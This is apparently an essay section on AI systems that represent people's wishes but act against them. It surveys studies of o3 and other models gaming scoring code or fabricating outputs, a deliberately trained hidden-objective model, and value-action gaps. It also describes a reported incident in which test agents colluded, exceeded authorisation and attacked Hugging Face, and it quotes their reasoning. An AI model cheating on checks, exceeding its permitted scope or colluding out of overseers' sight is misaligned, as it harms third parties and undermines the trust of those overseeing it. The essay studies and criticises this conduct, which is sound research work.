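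Asking o3 not to cheat did little to stop it. On the task where it had cheated in every run, METR tried different instructions 20 times each and counted how often o3's first response described a plan to cheat. The rate was 80% with the original instructions, 80% with "Please do not cheat", 70% with "Please do not reward hack", and 95% when METR asked for methods the task's designer had probably intended. The variation may be chance, since the difference between 80% and 70% is only two attempts out of 20.

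METR found a clear case in which o3 could state a user's wish that it had just acted against. This doesn't show that o3 always represented the user's wishes correctly, because the ten "no" answers all concerned a single plan, and on some other tasks o3 reliably answered that its conduct was what the user wanted.

Other researchers have found similar behaviour outside programming. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models in eight settings. In one, the model's tasks included summarising an article, but the file for that task was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed this, read the scoring code, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary. All the leading models they tested gamed the score at least sometimes in most of the settings. Telling a model not to do so substantially reduced the rate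 but didn't bring it to zero, which is still more encouraging than METR's result.

### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective it would not reveal, to see whether auditors could discover it. The objective was to exploit errors in reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first taught the model about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited errors it had been taught about but not trained to exploit. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it.

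Someone who asks for a soup recipe doesn't want chocolate in the soup, and the model could presumably have said so. It therefore had access to both the user's preferences and the reward model's, and training had made the reward model's preferences guide its answers. The experiment suggests that a description of someone's preferences can steer a system if training connects it to the system's choices, and that accuracy alone doesn't determine which description will do so. Because the researchers built this model on purpose, the experiment can't show how often the same thing happens by accident.

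### Stated values and chosen actions

A system can also act against values it claims as its own. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked models about 56 values in 132 settings, each pairing a country with a topic, such as health in Nigeria. Each model first said how far it agreed with a value, then chose between two actions, only one of which expressed that value. An action expressing social power, for example, might be choosing the whole family's doctor and making sure everyone obeys. In the Nigerian health setting, GPT-4o-mini rejected social power and then chose the action that expressed it.

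Shen and colleagues measured consistency with a score from 0 to 1. GPT-4o-mini did best, at 0.56, and GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, at 0.18. These figures make the gap look larger than it is, because the score leaves out every case in which a model endorsed a value both times. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in 1,144 of all 7,392 cases, or about 15%. The "actions" were also only written sentences that the models chose between, so the study compared two kinds of answer.

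The size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers ask. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models rank 16 values, first by comparing them in the abstract and then through choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When the models had to pick a side every time, Llama 3.1 405B's two rankings correlated at about 0.2. When it could answer that two abstract values were equal or that it depended, the correlation rose to about 0.7. But when models could also avoid choosing in the dilemmas, many made so few definite choices that the correlation fell to around zero or below.

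Much of the apparent hypocrisy may therefore come from forcing a model to answer when it has no settled preference. Many people would also say "it depends" if asked whether honesty matters more than kindness.

Mahajan and colleagues then gave each model its own ranking of values as an instruction before it faced the dilemmas. This didn't reliably make its choices more consistent with the ranking, and it made the Claude models less consistent. A list of 16 abstract values may be a poor guide to a particular dilemma, but the result still shows that giving a model a statement of values is not enough to make it choose by them.

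### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete by the permitted method. Most were trying to find out how the scoring worked so that they could pass anyway.

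These agents wrote that they were exceeding their instructions as they did so. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one reasoned. Another accepted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues concluded that ethical concerns very rarely limited what the agents did. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent did.

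But the concerns sometimes changed what the agents did. One agent refused to take part. Another proposed emailing a real researcher to ask for access to data, and asked the other agents for their consent. One of them vetoed the email as social engineering, meaning an attempt to manipulate a person into giving access, and the agent that had proposed it dropped the idea. So the agents could obey a limit they represented, although they usually didn't.

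The conclusion that agents knew they were doing something unintended comes from checking only 10 to 30 transcripts. The investigators also relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for much of their analysis, even though other copies of that model had joined the attack. The investigators found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, so it probably made the agents' motives look better than they were.

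### The genie that knows but doesn't care

Researchers had been arguing for years about whether the danger from AI came from what it would fail to understand. In one of Yudkowsky's early examples, someone whose mother is trapped in a building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and a genie throws her out. Nate Soares, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the example of Mickey Mouse telling a magic broom to fill a cauldron. Mickey leaves out everything else he cares about, and the broom floods the room.

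OpenAI's GPT-4 did not make mistakes like these when it came out in 2023. Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He distinguished two problems: specifying a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does, and getting an AI to care about what the function recommends. Barnett argued that MIRI had treated both as hard, and quoted Soares's 2016 remark that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human would be "no easy task". GPT-4 now seemed close to solving the first problem, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer.

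Barnett stressed that he wasn't accusing MIRI of expecting an AI to misunderstand people. An AI that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent, whereas GPT-4 gave its judgements openly, in a form developers could use.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was shaping its preferences. In his view, the complexity of human wishes mattered because a complicated target is harder to put into an AI's preferences than a simple one, even if the AI can describe the target perfectly. Soares recalled people saying that an AI could obviously learn about human values from Wikipedia, but that "the hard bit is in making it care". Bensinger, who also worked at MIRI, said the three of them didn't see good language understanding as a major step towards solving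 the problem.

Bensinger wrote about the distinction between understanding what people want and pursuing it in a 2013 essay, "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care". He imagined programmers who give a simple AI a goal and let it improve itself. By the time it is clever enough to understand what they meant, it is already pursuing the goal as they wrote it. They can't solve this by telling it to adopt better values once it understands them, because they would have to code that instruction too, with the same risk of error.

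Barnett reads the essay as a warning about specifying goals, in which the genie cares very much about the goal in its code and is indifferent only to what the programmers intended. That seems right, so the essay's argument doesn't transfer neatly to language models, whose goals nobody writes out by hand. The essay's title describes o3's conduct better than the argument does, since o3 doesn't look much like an agent with one fixed objective if it cheats in 30% of runs on one set of tests and under 1% on another.

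In the comments on Barnett's post, someone summed up his proposal as a short program that calls GPT and asks it what is good. A critic answered that a program could just as easily dial a random phone number and ask whoever picked up, and that nobody thinks this would help. Others replied that a stranger on the phone would be slow and know nothing about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the system making the decision.

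METR found that o3 could correctly condemn its own plan, so developers might train models by penalising every plan that a model judges to be cheating. METR calls this an obvious strategy but warns that it would also encourage cheating that the judge can't detect, and says OpenAI has seen models respond to such training by cheating in cleverer ways. The function Barnett described, which judges outcomes about as well as a person, may therefore be good enough to answer questions but not to use in training.

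Since 2025, people who share MIRI's worry have been able to point to real systems. METR wrote that the models understood what users wanted but seemed misaligned with their goals. In the LessWrong discussion of the Hugging Face report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one participant said that agents had shown no interest in what the people who set the task really wanted, and that this "was already predicted long ago". Another put much of the blame on the test, which told agents to hack and gave many of them impossible tasks. Impossible tasks help explain why the agents looked for another way to pass, but not why they so rarely stopped when they recognised that the attack was unauthorised.

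More optimistic writers still see the models' grasp of morality as good news. The 2026 paper on power-seeking discussed earlier uses this grasp to question whether a superintelligence would be morally primitive. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, had already considered whether GPT-4 might only predict human morality without caring about it. He thought this less plausible than the simpler explanation that its good behaviour carries over to new situations, as a person's would.

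o3 gives that explanation some support, because METR detected no cheating in more than 99% of its runs on the broader tests. But many of those runs may have offered no easy way to cheat. Vojta Kovarik, who commented on Barnett's post, took a position between the two sides. He thought that current models do care about people's preferences, and that the problem is to make powerful ones care robustly, even under much more pressure to achieve a goal. The later evidence fits this quite well, since the worst behaviour occurred where the honest route was hard or impossible and a better score seemed within reach.

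### Other explanations

Another participant asked what it would mean for a model to predict human preferences without having them, and how anyone could know. If holding a value means being disposed to choose by it, then o3 didn't value following the user's intention enough to do so in those runs. There are several possible reasons why it didn't.

One possibility is that the knowledge was not active when o3 made its plan. METR asked about the user's intention only afterwards, and the question may have prompted o3 to consider something that had played no part in its planning. *BAITBENCH* (2026) provides evidence from what agents wrote while they worked. It planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and studied 681 runs in which two judges agreed that the agent had cheated. In 291 runs the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. In another 113, about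 a sixth of the total, it questioned whether the method was valid but submitted the result anyway. Inactive knowledge could explain many of the other runs, but it can't easily explain those 113.

If the relevant knowledge were merely inactive, more time to reason should often help. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that all six models they compared gamed the score more often at high reasoning effort than at low, although three of the differences were within the margin of error. However, the two Claude models gamed it at least as often with no reasoning as at high effort, so a little reasoning may have helped them.

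Researchers could test the explanation more directly by looking inside a model. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) does this for 3,194 decisions by the model gpt-oss-20b in a grid world, a simple map on which the best move is always known. The researchers read the model's beliefs about its situation from its internal activity, before and after it reasons, and infer its preferences from its moves. They can then ask whether a bad move came from a false belief, a bad preference or a failure to act on either. A user's intentions are much harder to locate in a model than a position on a grid, but the same method might eventually show whether a model represented those intentions when it decided to cheat.

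A second explanation is that training rewards this behavior. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well, which can include cheating. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after such training and found that it raised the rate of cheating by 32% to 170%. The increase averaged 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because some of the models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat before the training.

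This explanation is probably correct as far as it goes, and it is compatible with the claim that a model can represent a wish without holding it. It describes how a model could come to do so, much as commission can teach a salesman to sell people insurance he knows they don't need. Training can also make a model less likely to act against what people want. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) distinguishes a model's grasp of how an evaluator works from its willingness to exploit it. In its coding environment, models visibly cheated only once they had a measurable grasp of the evaluator, but safety behaviour could partly stop them from acting on that grasp.

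The third possibility is that o3's "no" was a separate prediction, in which it judged the plan as it would have judged anyone's, without access to what had produced it. METR could test this by showing o3 the plan as somebody else's work. If o3 gave the same answer, that would still show that it can represent the user's wishes, but it would be little evidence of what o3 represented while planning.

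This objection applies less to the Hugging Face transcripts, since the agents mentioned the limits of their task before or during the attack. But what a model writes may not reflect what determines its choice. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues noticed that models mentioned the scoring more often after reinforcement learning, but couldn't tell whether the models were also considering it more.

### Why acquaintance is a different question

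One clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a system that accurately represents what people want will always act on it. The agents that wrote that the user hadn't authorised the attack, then carried on with it, come very close to being one.

A weaker claim, that better understanding makes concern more likely, could still be true. Mahajan and colleagues found that more capable models acted more consistently with the values they stated, with a correlation of 0.58 across 16 models. The correlation appeared under only one of three procedures, in which the models could be neutral about abstract values but not in the dilemmas. More capable models have also usually had more training of every kind, so even a reliable correlation would not show that understanding was responsible.

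None of this counts against Pearce, who can say that these systems feel nothing. Yudkowsky would also expect a system to ignore people's wishes if training had not led it to care about them, so these cases can't show which of them is right. Psychopathic offenders are a better test, because they have felt pain themselves.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* includes a commenter's question about the emotional language in the agents' reasoning, such as "OH MY GOD!" when one found the others' messages. The commenter wondered whether intense emotion, felt or not, had contributed to the agents' choices. The investigators had not studied this systematically. Even if the agents felt excitement, they would have been acquainted with their own state, not that of anyone at Hugging Face.

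The wishes in these cases are also the wrong kind to test Pearce's view. The people who set o3's task wanted a fast program and an honest result. Those wishes did not involve suffering, so it is hard to see what feeling o3 would need to share to understand them fully, and a system that had felt every human pain might still cheat on a programming test.

The Hugging Face agents showed something like concern for one another, but they did not extend their help to the company they were attacking. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Some of the agents called this altruistic in their reasoning. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain it. If so, developers had given them a disposition to help others without first giving them feelings, as far as anyone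 knows. Semler thought engineers could do this for a robot.
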